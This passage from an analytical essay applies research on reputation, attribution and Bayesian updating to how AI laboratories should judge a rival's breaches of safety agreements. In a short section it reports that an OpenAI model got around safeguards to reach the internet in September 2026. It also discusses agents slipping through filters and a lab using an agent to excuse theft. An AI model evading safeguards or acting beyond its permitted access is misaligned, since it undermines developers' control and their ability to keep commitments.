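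Other scholars think past conduct matters more straightforwardly. Crescenzi, in *How Reputation Matters in International Relations*, gives the example of Tsar Alexander, who based his expectations before the French invasion of 1812 partly on how Napoleon had treated other states. The case is good evidence that rulers learn from a rival's record, but it is weak evidence against Mercer, because Napoleon's conduct was unwelcome to Alexander and under both theories he could attribute it to Napoleon's character.

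The interest rates of 1872 are a better test. Investors welcome repayment, so if they attributed it to circumstances, governments with good repayment records should have borrowed on the same terms as governments with no record. Those with good records paid at least 2.5 percentage points less. Investors did give borrowers credit for welcome conduct, at least when their own money was at stake and they could compare many borrowers. A defender of Mercer can reply that ministers in a crisis watch only one or two rivals, rarely learn whether their explanation was correct, and may never suffer for being wrong. The officials who judge compliance with AI agreements will probably be more like those ministers than like bondholders.

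### Failures of competence and failures of integrity

The theories of Tomz and Mercer both leave out a rival that tried to comply and failed. A rival commits a failure of integrity if it could have kept its promise but chose not to, and a failure of competence if it meant to keep the promise but lacked the skill or controls. Gill gives an example of a failure of competence from 1979, when the US Treasury paid some holders of its securities late. The payments were late because Congress had been slow to raise the federal borrowing limit, the number of small investors had grown, and the Treasury's own operations had broken down, not because anyone had decided that the United States would stop paying its debts.

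In experiments published in 2004, Kim, Ferrin, Cooper and Dirks found that an apology repaired trust better than a denial when the accusation concerned competence, but a denial worked better when it concerned integrity. The usual explanation is that people think a competent person can sometimes fail but an honest person doesn't cheat, so admitting to cheating does more harm than the apology can undo. An apology also worked better than a denial if proof of guilt emerged later, while a denial worked better if the accused turned out to be innocent.

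A rival accused of cheating has reason to mislead its accuser. It may deny the breach, or it may apologise for a deliberate breach as if it were an honest mistake. The accuser therefore needs evidence that the rival doesn't control.

Suppose there is a 0.95 chance that B intends to comply this quarter and an independent 0.90 chance that its controls are good enough. B complies only if both are true, so A's trust in B is 0.95 × 0.90, or about 0.86. If B breaches, the chance that it did so deliberately is 0.05 ÷ 0.145, or 34%. Suppose also that a laboratory would report an accidental breach within a week eight times in ten, but a deliberate one only two times in ten. A report within the week lowers the chance that the breach was deliberate to 12%, while no report within the week raises it to 68%.

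The distinction is harder to apply when an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, breaks a rule that its developer meant to keep. In September 2026, for example, an OpenAI model got around safeguards to reach the internet. Suppose B has promised A that no model in training will have access to the internet, and an agent finds a way through B's filters. B did not choose this, and the agent made no promise to A, but B still failed to deliver the outcome it promised. If B had promised only to maintain filters of an agreed standard, and had done so, there would be no breach.

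A first escape of this kind looks like a failure of competence. It is weak evidence about B's honesty, and also about B's skill if A's own agents sometimes get through similar filters.

If B learns that its filters don't hold but keeps running the same agents behind them because stopping would be expensive, the next escape results partly from B's choice. The agent behaves the same way both times, but the second escape is evidence about B's integrity as well as its competence. A would therefore want to know what B's managers had been told, and when.

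People may be too forgiving when a rival breaks an AI safety agreement through incompetence. An accountant who misreads the tax code will probably do better next year, but a laboratory that can't contain this year's agents will be trying to contain more capable ones next year, so its controls may become less adequate even as its engineers improve them. If A's estimate of the probability that B's controls are good enough falls from 0.90 to 0.60, its trust in B falls from 0.86 to 0.57, even though its view of B's intentions hasn't changed. B can at least repair its controls and let inspectors test the repair, which would be impossible for a change in its intentions.

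A laboratory could also use an agent as an excuse. If it wanted to steal a competitor's results, it could give an agent a broad goal and weak restrictions, then claim to be surprised by what the agent did. To rule this out, A would need the agent's instructions and a record of the restrictions B had placed on it.

### How the accused shape the explanation

A rival accused of a breach will try to influence how others explain it. Morse and Pratt (2019), in *Compliance and Contestation*, describe this as a two-stage process. They borrow the first stage from research on how companies handle scandals and the second from how defence lawyers argue for lighter sentences.

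In the first stage, the accused state tries to avoid responsibility. It may present itself as a victim by claiming that the accusation is false or that the accuser is biased. After the World Anti-Doping Agency accused Russia in 2015 of running a state doping programme, Russian officials called the charges baseless and said the agency's chairman had singled Russia out at the urging of Western states.

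The state may instead accept the facts but call the violation an accident. Morse and Pratt include under this heading claims that the state lacked the capacity to comply, that another rule required what it did, or that someone else was to blame. Sweden blamed Egypt after it sent two asylum seekers there in 2001 and the Egyptian authorities tortured them. It said that it had sought assurances and visited the men in prison, and that Egypt had misled it. Kyrgyzstan defended its return of a group of asylum seekers to Uzbekistan by citing its obligations under a regional security organisation.

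In the second stage, the accused tries to persuade others that the violation is a poor predictor of how it will behave in future. It can play down the violation by saying that the harm was small or the circumstances were exceptional. It can also recommit to the rules, which is harder because it then has to strengthen its procedures or compensate the victims.

Laboratories already use some of these arguments. When Anthropic reviewed its own shortfalls, it called one definition ambiguous, which is an accident frame in Morse and Pratt's terms, and judged the risks minimal, which is a form of diminishment. Both claims may have been true, and Anthropic disclosed the shortfalls itself rather than in response to an accusation.

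Morse and Pratt expect an accused state's argument to depend on what it has at stake. A state that benefits from an agreement will avoid attacking the body that monitors compliance and will say the breach was an accident, while a state with little at stake will claim to be a victim. States are more likely to apologise and recommit when the violation has become a serious political issue at home. The theory is plausible, but Morse and Pratt illustrate it with only two detailed cases, Sweden and Israel, both democracies accused of breaking the rules against torture.

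If the theory holds for AI agreements, A should not treat B's choice of defence as a sign of guilt or innocence, because a B that values the agreement would avoid attacking the inspectors whether or not it is guilty. If B does attack them, A learns mainly that B places little value on the agreement, and should lower its estimate of how long B will stay in it. But an innocent laboratory may really be facing biased inspectors, so A should check for bias before drawing this inference.

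The content of an excuse can be more useful than its type, because some excuses are easy to check. If B says that its cloud provider exceeded the computing limit by mistake, A can ask to see the order that B placed. If B says that its government required the run, there should be a written instruction. In the cases Morse and Pratt collected, European governments often defend their extraditions by citing specific improvements in the receiving country's human rights record, but Russia and Morocco never do. Morse and Pratt think European governments can rely on this argument because they already have good reputations on human rights.

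Recommitment is better evidence when it is a costly signal than when it is a bare promise to do better. If B deletes the model it trained in breach of the agreement and lets A's inspectors confirm the deletion, it gives up what it gained by cheating. Accepting weak excuses is risky because, as Morse and Pratt warn, an excuse that works for one state creates a loophole for others.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

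After hearing the rival's excuses, A still has to decide whether the rival would cheat in any conditions, cheats only under pressure, or can't control its own systems. The table lists what A should expect to find in each case.

| Evidence | B is a lemon | B is a fair-weather | B's controls failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| When preparations began | Before any unusual pressure | After the pressure appeared | There were none |
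| Other laboratories in the same position | Most complied | Many also breached | Those with similar controls had similar failures |
| B's internal records | Managers planned to hide the run | Managers weighed the promise against the threat | Managers ordered compliance |
| B's later conduct | It breaches again in calm conditions | It complies once the pressure ends | Breaches stop when B fixes the fault |

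Timing is probably the easiest of these to establish. If B ordered the computing capacity in January for its April run, and the third laboratory released its model in March, B can't have been responding to the release, although it may have known the release was coming. Comparing B with other laboratories is also powerful, but it requires enough laboratories in the same position, and only a few companies train the largest models.

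Before A settles on an explanation of B's conduct, it can also test itself by asking how it would explain the same act by an ally or one of its own teams. If A would excuse a late safety report from a friendly laboratory as an oversight but calls B's late report a deception, it should be able to name the facts that justify the difference.

The best test of how A explains B's behavior is a quarter in which B complies when A expected a breach. If A reasons as Tomz describes, it will trust B more, but if it reasons as Mercer describes, it will look for the circumstance that forced B to comply. That search is reasonable, since inspection or a shortage of chips might explain B's compliance, but A should trust B more if it finds no such cause.

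Even with good records of a rival's conduct and circumstances, it can be unclear whether a breach caused distrust or distrust caused the breach. Fourakis (2022) takes up the same problem in research on debt, where a default may ruin a country's reputation, or a bad reputation may raise its interest payments until it defaults. Distrust between laboratories could likewise lead to a breach. If laboratory A prepares to race because it expects laboratory B to cheat, B may see those preparations and decide that holding back is too risky. A would then record a breach under pressure that A itself had helped to create. A can learn more from B's conduct in a quarter when the pressure on B rose for reasons unconnected with A, such as an unexpected release by a third laboratory.

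## Weighing a breach against a record of compliance

Suppose B keeps its agreement with A for two years and then breaks it. Once A has settled on the most likely explanation for the breach, it still has to decide how much the two years of compliance count. People tend to lose trust faster than they gain it, and this is often correct, though it can look like a prejudice against good news. Asymmetric updating, which means changing a belief more after a breach than after an act of compliance, follows from Bayes' rule whenever reliable rivals seldom breach and opportunists often comply.

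### How much compliance offsets one breach

In the running example, a breach divides the odds that B is reliable by eight, while a quarter of compliance multiplies them by only about 1.6. Four compliant quarters multiply the odds by 6.3, which is not quite enough to offset the breach, and five multiply them by nearly 10. A should therefore wait for five quarters of compliance before trusting B as much as it did before the breach.

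The number changes with how often each type complies:

| Reliable rival complies | Opportunist complies | A breach divides the odds by | Compliance multiplies the odds by | Compliant quarters needed to offset a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 8 | 1.58 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 0.60 | 40 | 1.65 | 8 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 2 | 1.33 | 3 |
| 0.95 | 0.20 | 16 | 4.75 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 2 | 1.06 | 13 |

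If accidents make reliable rivals breach in one quarter out of five, three compliant quarters are enough to make up for a breach. The results in the last two rows are less obvious. When a promise is hard to keep, a breach does twice as much damage as in the main example, but B can repair it in half a year. When a promise is so easy, or inspection so strict, that an opportunist complies nine times in ten, a breach only halves the odds. Yet B needs more than three years to restore them, because each compliant quarter raises them so little.

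Imperfect checks also slow the recovery. With the error rates assumed earlier, a reported breach divides the odds by about 4.8 and a clean report multiplies them by only 1.21, so A needs nine clean reports to offset one reported breach.

If B's type never changes, the order of events doesn't affect A's estimate. Eight compliant quarters raise the probability that B is reliable from 0.60 to 0.98, and a breach in the ninth lowers it only to 0.88. But if B's leadership has a one in ten chance of changing each quarter, as in the earlier example, the eight good quarters raise the estimate only to 0.89, and the breach lowers it to 0.51, since the people who built the record may have left. Before deciding how much credit to give B for two good years, A should find out whether the same people are still in charge, which could matter more than anything else about the breach.

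How far trust should fall also depends on where it starts. In the main example, an observer who gives B a 0.9 chance of being reliable should lower that estimate by 37 percentage points after a breach and raise it by only 3 after an act of compliance. A survey showing that trust falls further than it rises is therefore not enough to show that observers are making a mistake.

### Evidence that bad news weighs more

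In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, Slovic (1993) wrote about public distrust of the people who manage hazards such as nuclear power. His asymmetry principle holds that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. His survey, archived as *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992* (Slovic, 1998), asked people to judge separately how much each of 45 invented news items about a nuclear power plant would raise or lower their trust in the plant's management. Bad news changed their trust much more than good news did.

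The study doesn't settle whether the respondents overreacted, because it didn't match the good and bad items for how much they revealed about the managers. Both honest and dishonest managers will have years without an accident, but only dishonest ones are likely to falsify a safety report, so a sensible person should react more to the falsified report. The respondents were also predicting their own reactions to single events, whereas A has to weigh a breach against a record.

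Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, found the same pattern when they asked 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Many Britons already disliked such food, though, so bad news may have counted for more because it agreed with their views. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) similarly reports two American surveys in which people's reactions depended both on whether the news was good or bad and on how much they already trusted the nuclear industry or the food supply. A government that already distrusted its rival could therefore react strongly to bad news without being especially sensitive to breaches.

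An experiment on personal character comes closer to A's problem, because the people being judged had a history. *Moral contamination* describes a person who knocks a child down and breaks the child's arm, either on purpose or by accident. Participants rated how bad the person was, with higher numbers meaning worse.

| Earlier conduct | On purpose | By accident |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 5.15 | 1.44 |
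| Neutral | 5.67 | 2.58 |
| Extremely immoral | 6.78 | 6.11 |

People judged a person with a good past significantly less harshly for accidental harm, but not for deliberate harm. Their judgements of an extremely immoral person did not differ significantly between accidental and deliberate harm.

If observers judge laboratories in this way, a good record will help B when its controls fail but do little for it when it cheats. A would be too harsh if it gave the record no weight at all, since by Bayes' rule B's earlier compliance should count whatever the breach was. The experiment doesn't show that people ignore the record entirely. The good person got a slightly lower rating for the deliberate act, and participants were rating the whole person, so an accident could hardly make someone who was already extremely immoral look much better.

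The reassurance game that Yoder and Haynes ran provides better evidence of a real mistake, because some players lost money by giving too little weight to a partner's cooperation. People could give breaches too much weight relative to compliance either by discounting good conduct or by overrating breaches, but the first explanation has firmer support.

### Bad impressions that remain open to change

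Siegel, Mathys and colleagues (2018) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Beliefs about bad people are volatile*. Their participants watched two "agents" repeatedly decide whether to give another person painful electric shocks for money. The researchers generated both agents' choices with a model. The bad agent would deliver a shock for £0.43, while the good agent required £2.40. Participants predicted each choice, immediately learned whether they were right, and rated how nasty or nice the agent was after every third choice. In most of the studies, they also rated how sure they felt.

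The design removed the imbalance in Slovic's survey. The two agents were about equally far from what people expect of an average person, and their choices were equally informative, so an ideal Bayesian observer would have learned about both at almost the same rate. But the participants were less certain about the bad agent and changed their minds about it more readily.

Siegel and colleagues fitted a learning model to the predictions. As *Modeling Morality in 3‐D* explains, the model changes a belief by the size of the surprise multiplied by how uncertain the belief was beforehand, so the same news changes an uncertain belief more. In the first three studies, with 38, 163 and 135 participants, the volatility of beliefs about the bad agent was higher by 0.43 to 0.51 on the model's logarithmic scale. A gap of 0.5 means the average variance of the beliefs differs by about 20%. In the first study,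 an ideal observer would have shown a gap of 0.015. The difference persisted in the third study, where the agents' choices were noisier.

In a fourth study, with 220 participants, the effect appeared for moral character but not for basketball skill. An observer who thinks a rival dishonest may therefore be readier to revise that opinion than one who thinks it incompetent, though findings about basketball skill may not apply to competence at containing AI agents.

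These results are compatible with Slovic's because Slovic asked how far trust falls when bad news arrives, while Siegel and colleagues asked how firmly people hold a bad opinion once they have formed it. A's estimate can fall a long way and still be easy to change. By Bayes' rule, its estimate that B is reliable falls from 0.60 to 0.16 after one breach, then climbs to 0.23, 0.32, 0.43, 0.54 and 0.65 over the next five compliant quarters. Siegel and colleagues add that much of the older research on negativity used rare, extreme acts such as theft and violence, which reveal more than ordinary kindness does. Todorov (2018), in *Flexible updating of beliefs in order to forgive*, likewise accepts that one immoral act is often enough for people to condemn someone, but that they leave themselves room to reconsider.

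A volatile belief about an agent can also become more negative quickly. *A Social Inference Model of Idealization and Devaluation* describes this flexibility as useful because it keeps an observer alert to worsening behaviour and allows cooperation to resume if behaviour improves. Participants were still cautious with the bad agent, and in the second study they entrusted the good agent with about twice as much money as the bad one.

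How far this applies to AI agreements depends on the breach. Siegel and colleagues deliberately studied conduct that was nasty rather than evil, and the agents could not hide anything. A late safety report is reasonably similar to that conduct, but a hidden training run resembles the extreme acts in the older research. A government that suspects concealment also won't get immediate and accurate feedback on its predictions.

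### Why good news may fail to register

Officials often seem to hold their bad opinions of rivals much more rigidly than Siegel's participants did. Jervis (1968), in *Hypotheses on Misperception*, argued that decision-makers fit new information into what they already believe, especially when the information is ambiguous and they are confident. He cited an experiment in which people needed more evidence to recognise playing cards with the suits and colours reversed than normal ones, and some at first mistook the reversed cards for normal ones.

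Jervis did not think this was necessarily irrational. No theory fits every fact, and a scientist who abandoned an established theory after every odd result would make no progress. Governments also have to allow for deception. But he thought decision-makers are more often too closed to new information than too open to it.

The running example helps distinguish reasonable caution from a closed mind. An observer who gives B only a 0.05 chance of being reliable should raise that to just 0.08 after one compliant quarter. This small increase is right, though an outsider might call it stubborn. The estimate should reach 0.34 after five compliant quarters and exceed one half after seven. If A's analysts still say 0.05 after seven compliant quarters, they have stopped learning from the evidence, unless they can show that B's compliance was uninformative, perhaps because B had no chips.

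John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state from 1953 to 1959, is the usual example of a closed mind. Holsti (1962), in *The belief system and national images*, assumed that decision-makers act on their image of another state and not directly on reality. Political psychologists took the "inherent bad faith model" from his study of Dulles. In this model, an observer presumes that a state is implacably hostile and dismisses any contrary sign as propaganda or weakness. *The self-sealing rhetoric of John Foster Dulles* finds a related habit, that Dulles tended to credit good outcomes to his own efforts and blame bad ones on things beyond his control, in his public statements on the Soviet "peace offensive" after Stalin's death and on Soviet disarmament efforts.

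Parts of that reasoning can be sound. If American pressure would have forced even a hostile Soviet government to make the same concession, the concession was little evidence of Soviet aims, just as compliance under strict inspection is little evidence about B. But an observer who would lower trust whether the rival made the concession or not breaks the rules of probability. If keeping a large army would be evidence of hostility, cutting it must be some evidence against hostility, however weak. Governments that disbelieved Iraq's disarmament risked the same error.

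Ullrich's *American Perceptions of Destalinisation* concludes that Dulles and President Eisenhower did change their view of the Soviet Union, but only in 1956, three years after Stalin died. For an AI agreement, a delay that long could matter as much as a refusal to learn, because the parties might train several generations of models in the meantime.

A government that is slow to revise its distrust of a rival may reject a sincere offer and never learn that it was sincere, whereas one that trusts a cheat usually finds out. Larson (1997), in *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations*, defines a missed opportunity as a situation in which at least one available alternative would have suited both sides better than no agreement. She argues that states miss such chances because policy-makers misread each other's motives, and that distrust can lead them to dismiss cooperative signals.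 Leaders may also have political reasons to maintain distrust, since an external enemy can help justify their rule or foreign policy. Her argument depends on what would have happened if states had acted differently, which nobody can observe.

A costly signal ought to overcome some of this resistance, but its effect depends on who receives it. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) tested this in *The Price of Peace*, using survey experiments with Americans about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. The signals most changed the minds of people who had needed the least reassurance, which polarized opinion. If the same happens inside a government, a costly concession by B might persuade officials who already favoured the agreement but not its opponents.

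Committees may not correct the problem. In a large experiment on how people judge an adversary's resolve, Kertzer and his co-authors found that groups started with higher estimates than individuals and revised them less after new information. Resolve differs from reliability, but governments and laboratories also tend to judge compliance in groups, so A should collect each adviser's estimate in writing before they meet.

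### Excusing a partner's breaches

Trust can be as resistant to evidence as distrust. Jervis pointed out that Neville Chamberlain, who wanted to appease Nazi Germany, and Winston Churchill, who opposed him, both interpreted ambiguous German acts to fit what they already believed. Churchill was right, but he had been no more open-minded than Chamberlain. A laboratory that has built its plans around a partner's restraint is in Chamberlain's position, because admitting that the partner cheats would mean admitting the plans were bad.

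Small breaches are especially tempting to excuse. Suppose B files a safety report late, and a reliable partner is 0.8 times as likely to do this as an opportunist. If A starts with a 0.90 probability that B is reliable, it should lower that estimate to 0.88. If A ignores the lapse because the change is so small, it will probably ignore the next one for the same reason. But four late reports should lower the estimate to 0.79, and ten should lower it to 0.49, provided each is separate evidence and not a repeat of one staffing problem. A can guard against this mistake by keeping a running total and never judging a lapse on its own.

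A may start with different priors for an ally and a rival, but it should apply the same likelihood ratio to the same act unless the circumstances differ.

### A test for overreaction and underreaction

A can check any change in trust by dividing the odds after the news by the odds before it. This gives the likelihood ratio that the change implies, and A can then consider whether that ratio is defensible.

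| Reaction | Probability that B is reliable, before and after | Implied ratio | What the observer would have to believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm after a breach | 0.60 to 0.05 | 0.035 | An opportunist is about 28 times as likely to breach |
| No change after compliance | 0.16 to 0.16 | 1 | An opportunist complies as often as a reliable rival |
| Loyalty after a breach | 0.90 to 0.88 | 0.81 | A reliable partner breaches nearly as often as an opportunist |

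If an opportunist breaches in 40% of quarters, the alarmed observer must think that a reliable laboratory breaches in only 1.4%, or about once in 18 years. A can compare that rate with its own record of honest mistakes. The loyal observer must think that a reliable laboratory breaches in about a third of quarters, a rate few managers would accept as a description of their own laboratory.

Another check needs only an observer's estimates before the quarter and after each possible outcome. Suppose A's managers start at 0.60, say they would move to 0.62 after compliance, and drop to 0.05 after a breach. The average of the two later estimates, weighted by the chance of each outcome, must equal the starting estimate, so before the quarter they must have put the chance of a breach at 0.02 ÷ 0.57, or 3.5%. If they instead thought the chance was about one in five, as the running example implies,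 a drop to 0.05 would make sense only if a quarter of compliance would have raised their estimate to about 0.73. In that case, they either lowered their estimate too much after the breach or would have raised it too little after compliance.

The ratio must fit what B did, as with the undeclared chips. If B hid a training run behind false records, a ratio far more damaging to B than one to eight may be easy to defend.

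Trusting a cheat could be disastrous, while distrusting an honest rival would be much less harmful, so A has good reason to demand more trust before relying on B, as when the threshold in the stag hunt rose to 0.75. An official might argue that A should also overreact to a breach by lowering its estimate of B's trustworthiness further than the evidence supports. But that would count the same fear twice, and A may then abandon an agreement that would have met even its cautious standard.

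## Deciding which other promises the evidence bears on

Rivals usually make each other more than one promise. Suppose B breaks its promise to limit training runs, and A lowers its estimate of the probability that B is reliable from 0.60 to 0.16. B has also promised to report accidents and to protect its models from theft, and A has no sign that B has broken either one. A has to decide whether to trust those promises less too. It faces a similar question if B's chief executive resigns, if B's government proposes a treaty, or if a third laboratory offers A the same kind of agreement that B broke.

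### Why doubts may stay with one kind of promise

Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, argue that a state has several reputations for keeping its word. Many scholars of international law have assumed that it has only one, which would mean that a breach of any agreement casts doubt on all the others. But the same state often keeps some agreements much more reliably than others, and its partners would be foolish to ignore the pattern. When Downs and Jones wrote, United Nations officials knew the United States as a country behind on its dues, while NATO officials knew it as one that paid its bills. Officials in each organization were aware of the other's experience but made plans based on their own.

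Downs and Jones explain the pattern by the burden of compliance, which rises and falls. A state keeps an agreement as long as the agreement's value to it outweighs the burden at the time. A breach therefore gives others reason to doubt a second agreement only if the same or similar pressures affect the burden of both agreements and the state values the second no more than the one it broke.

Suppose the competitive pressure on B to break its promises is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10 in any quarter. B values the training limit more than accident reporting, so it keeps the limit unless the pressure exceeds 9 but stops reporting accidents once the pressure exceeds 6. A can then expect B to keep the limit 90% of the time and report accidents 60% of the time. If B breaks the limit, the pressure must be above 9, so B will also stop reporting accidents while the pressure lasts.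 If A learns only that B failed to report an accident, the pressure must be above 6, and there is a one in four chance that it is above 9. A's trust in the training limit should then fall from 90% to 75%.

Downs and Jones would have A leave its trust in the more valuable promise unchanged. But in this example the smaller breach is still evidence that B is under pressure, so their second condition limits the loss of trust without ruling it out. Their first condition is firmer, because if the cost of protecting models depends on the skill of thieves and not on competition, A learns nothing from either breach about B's promise to protect them.

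How much a rival values a relationship also affects who should worry after a breach. After a few Haitian security men turned away American troops at Port-au-Prince, a US official complained of a blow to American credibility. Downs and Jones reply that no German official would have doubted American protection of Germany, which the United States valued far more. Small partners can learn the most from a breach against someone else, because the offender probably values them no more than the party it let down. If B stops sharing security warnings with one small laboratory, other small laboratories should worry more than A. But a breach of a joint limit on training affects every party, so A needs to know how much B values the agreement as a whole.

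A government may react to a breach in another field to apply pressure, rather than because its trust there has changed. The United States periodically threatened to oppose China's entry into the World Trade Organization because of its human rights record, but not its participation in environmental or arms agreements. Downs and Jones call this coercive linkage. A partner that has lost trust reduces its cooperation where another breach would hurt it most. One that is applying pressure chooses the areas where the offender will suffer most. If A's government responds to B's breach by blocking chip sales to B, B shouldn't conclude that A's government expects it to cheat on everything.

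### How much of the lesson to carry over

The legal scholar Andrew Guzman is the best-known defender of the view that a state's reputation extends across fields, though he does not claim that a state has only one reputation. Guzman (2006), in *Reputation and International Law*, calls complete separation between fields implausible but leaves open how much a breach in one field affects reputation in others. In a 2008 book, quoted by Brewster (2009) in *The limits of reputation on compliance*, he compared the effects of a breach to ripples on a lake, which weaken with distance. According to Brewster, Guzman reasoned that a state that breaks one obligation probably cares less about the future in general, which would make its other promises less reliable too.

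A can express the disagreement as a probability, *s*, that B's type is the same for both promises. If the types differ, B's conduct on the first promise is not evidence about its type on the second, and A's estimate for the second stays at 0.60. The table shows what A should believe about the second promise after seeing B's conduct on the first, assuming the compliance rates of the running example apply to both.

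| *s* | Probability that B is reliable on the second promise, after it keeps the first | After it breaks the first | Trust in the second promise after it breaks the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.66 |

Downs and Jones would usually choose a low value of *s*, except for new states and new regimes, which have not yet built separate records. They compare a teenager who has just moved into the neighbourhood with one you have known for years. If the newcomer botches a website he claimed he could build, you may also refuse to let him look after your house. If the familiar teenager botches it, you conclude only that he is bad at programming.

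Most parties to AI agreements are newcomers in this sense, so A should start with a fairly high *s* and lower it if B's records on the two promises diverge. If A starts at 0.5 and B breaks the training limit once but keeps the other promise for the next four quarters, *s* should fall to about 0.31.

Brewster objects that a breach in one field can even be evidence of reliability in another. A government led by a Green party might break a trade agreement that restricts environmental regulation and keep environmental treaties better than its predecessor did. Similarly, if B breaks a promise to publish its research because its safety staff judged the results too dangerous, A has some reason to put more trust in B's promise to protect its models. The table can't represent this case because it is based on the assumption that reliability on one promise never makes B less reliable on another. A has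 to go back to its explanation for the breach and ask what B was trying to achieve.

She also complains that Guzman's theory fits almost any outcome. When the United States raised steel tariffs in 2002 in violation of trade law, an analyst could have used the theory to predict either lasting damage to all American agreements or slight damage to agreements on politically sensitive goods. Before any breach, A should decide which promises it thinks belong together, just as it should make its other estimates in advance.

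### The prisoner-of-war experiment

*Reputation and Compliance with International Human Rights Law* (2019) reports paired survey experiments on how far doubts spread, conducted in late 2016 with 1,098 Americans and 1,000 South Koreans. All respondents read that South Korea had signed a security treaty with the United States that banned the mistreatment of prisoners of war. Some then read that an independent monitor had found that South Korea broke the treaty in its treatment of captured North Korean special forces. Others read that South Korea had complied.

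The two countries were now considering a new treaty. Americans rated how likely South Korea was to keep it, and South Koreans rated how likely Americans were to believe that South Korea would. The breach lowered these ratings by 23.3 percentage points among Americans and 12.6 among South Koreans when the new treaty was about protecting historical artefacts in war. The two figures are not comparable because translation and other national differences may have affected them.

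Respondents who had read about the breach considered one of three new treaties: another on prisoners, the one on artefacts, or a trade agreement on tariffs.

| Change in the new treaty's subject | Change in Americans' own belief | Change in the belief South Koreans expected of Americans |
|---|---|---|
| From prisoners to artefacts | +4.7 points | +5.9 points |
| From artefacts to tariffs | +10.0 points | +1.7 points, not statistically significant |

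Americans' doubts weakened as the subject grew more distant, much as Guzman's ripples would suggest. South Koreans expected those doubts to ease somewhat once the subject was no longer prisoners, but they did not expect Americans to distinguish between artefacts and tariffs. One South Korean wrote, "We already lost their trust."

The breach still considerably reduced Americans' trust in a related promise, since the 23.3-point drop concerned artefacts, and South Korea had not been accused of a breach on that subject. The tariff result is harder to interpret because no respondents considered the tariff treaty after reading that South Korea had complied. Americans may simply expect most countries to keep tariff agreements. Many Americans wrote that the issues were separate, which counts against this explanation, but a comparison group would have been better evidence.

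The choice of countries also limits what A can infer. Americans may have excused a friendly country's breach as an isolated lapse, and they might extend their doubts further if the offender were a rival. South Korea depends on the alliance much more than the United States does, which may have made its citizens unusually anxious. The respondents were members of the public, not officials. The American sample leaned liberal, but weighting it to match the population did not change the findings.

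If B's managers misjudge A as the South Koreans misjudged Americans, they will expect a breach to end A's trust in all their promises. This gives them an extra reason to comply before any breach. After one, they may see little point in keeping their other promises, even though A still trusts many of them.

### Whose reputation it is

Brewster objects mainly that Guzman treats a state as one long-lived person. Governments make the decisions, and a government that expects to leave office in two years may not care how a breach will harm the state in ten. Observers can also see elections and may expect a new government to behave differently. When the United States left the Iran nuclear agreement after a change of president, other governments had to judge whether the exit reflected on the state or only on the new president.

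How long a bad reputation lasts depends on what observers blame for the breach. Brewster's example is the treatment of detainees at Guantanamo Bay, which many commentators considered a violation of the Geneva Conventions. If other governments blamed the Bush administration, its successor could repair the damage fairly easily. If they blamed the policies that American voters would accept, repair would take a series of more moderate governments. If they blamed the constitution for giving presidents so much discretion in wartime, only a constitutional change or a long record of restraint would reassure them.

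Renshon, Dafoe and Huth (2018), in *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*, propose that reputation should attach to whoever has the most influence over the decision. They tested this on 1,804 Americans, who read about a territorial dispute between Country A and Country B. The experiment randomly varied whether Country A had stood firm or backed down in earlier disputes, whether it had the same leader then, and whether its leader had complete control of foreign policy or very little.

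A record of standing firm raised the estimated chance that the country would stand firm again from 35% to 80%. When the leader had complete control, the record raised estimates by 51 points if the same leader was still in office and by 28 points if a new one had taken over. This 23-point gap narrowed to about 16 points when the leader had very little control. In a second experiment, about a confrontation between the United States and Iran, the gap was 11 points for an influential leader and 5 for a weak one. These results support the rule, although people gave even weak leaders some of the credit or blame.

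In the running example, A returned to an estimate of 0.60 whenever B's leadership changed. That rule suits a laboratory whose founder decides everything. But people in the first experiment kept roughly half of what they had learned even when a leader with complete control left. If A did the same after B's breach, its estimate would be 0.38. The experiment measured how people reason about standing firm in a crisis, so it can't establish the right share for a laboratory. A can make a better estimate by finding out who approved the forbidden run. Renshon and colleagues add that leaders with similar backgrounds are likely to behave alike. If B's new chief executive was its head of research when it broke the limit, A has little reason to return to 0.60.

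The same rule helps A's government decide what to conclude about B's government. If B's government ordered the run, the breach is direct evidence about whether it keeps its own promises. If B hid the run from its regulator, the breach is evidence about how well the regulator can control laboratories. That matters a great deal for a treaty on training but hardly at all for a promise about the government's own military systems. A regulator that discovered and reported the run would deserve more trust than before.

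*The Domestic Sources of International Reputation* argues that observers can also learn from choices a leader makes at home, and that these choices are more informative when the stakes resemble those of an international crisis, a condition close to Downs and Jones's first. By the same reasoning, A could learn something about B's promises to rivals from whether B kept an expensive safety promise to its own staff.

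Whether A should trust other laboratories less depends on whether they face the pressure that led B to cheat. If a new method has made large training runs much cheaper, every laboratory is more tempted to cheat, and A should lower its trust in all of them without thinking worse of their character. If B cheated because one investor threatened to withdraw, A has no reason to doubt a laboratory with secure funding.

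### Whether leaders consult the record at all

The political scientist Daryl Press makes the more radical claim that leaders judge a threat by the other side's present power and interests and do not consult its past conduct. *Revisiting Reputation* (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, 2015) rejects this conclusion but describes the evidence behind it. Press studied European politics in the 1930s and Soviet-American relations in the Cold War, and found no evidence that Nazi leaders or American policy-makers predicted what an opponent would do from its record of backing down. Ted Hopf likewise found that Soviet leaders did not draw conclusions about Europe or East Asia from American conduct in peripheral regions.

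A good argument for reasoning this way is that leaders in a crisis have strong reasons to be accurate and can often observe an opponent's forces and stakes directly. That information is more useful than an earlier dispute over something else. In the running example, Press would be almost exactly right under perfect inspection. Both types then comply almost equally often, so A's conclusions about B's type can change its trust by only one percentage point. B's record matters much more without inspection.

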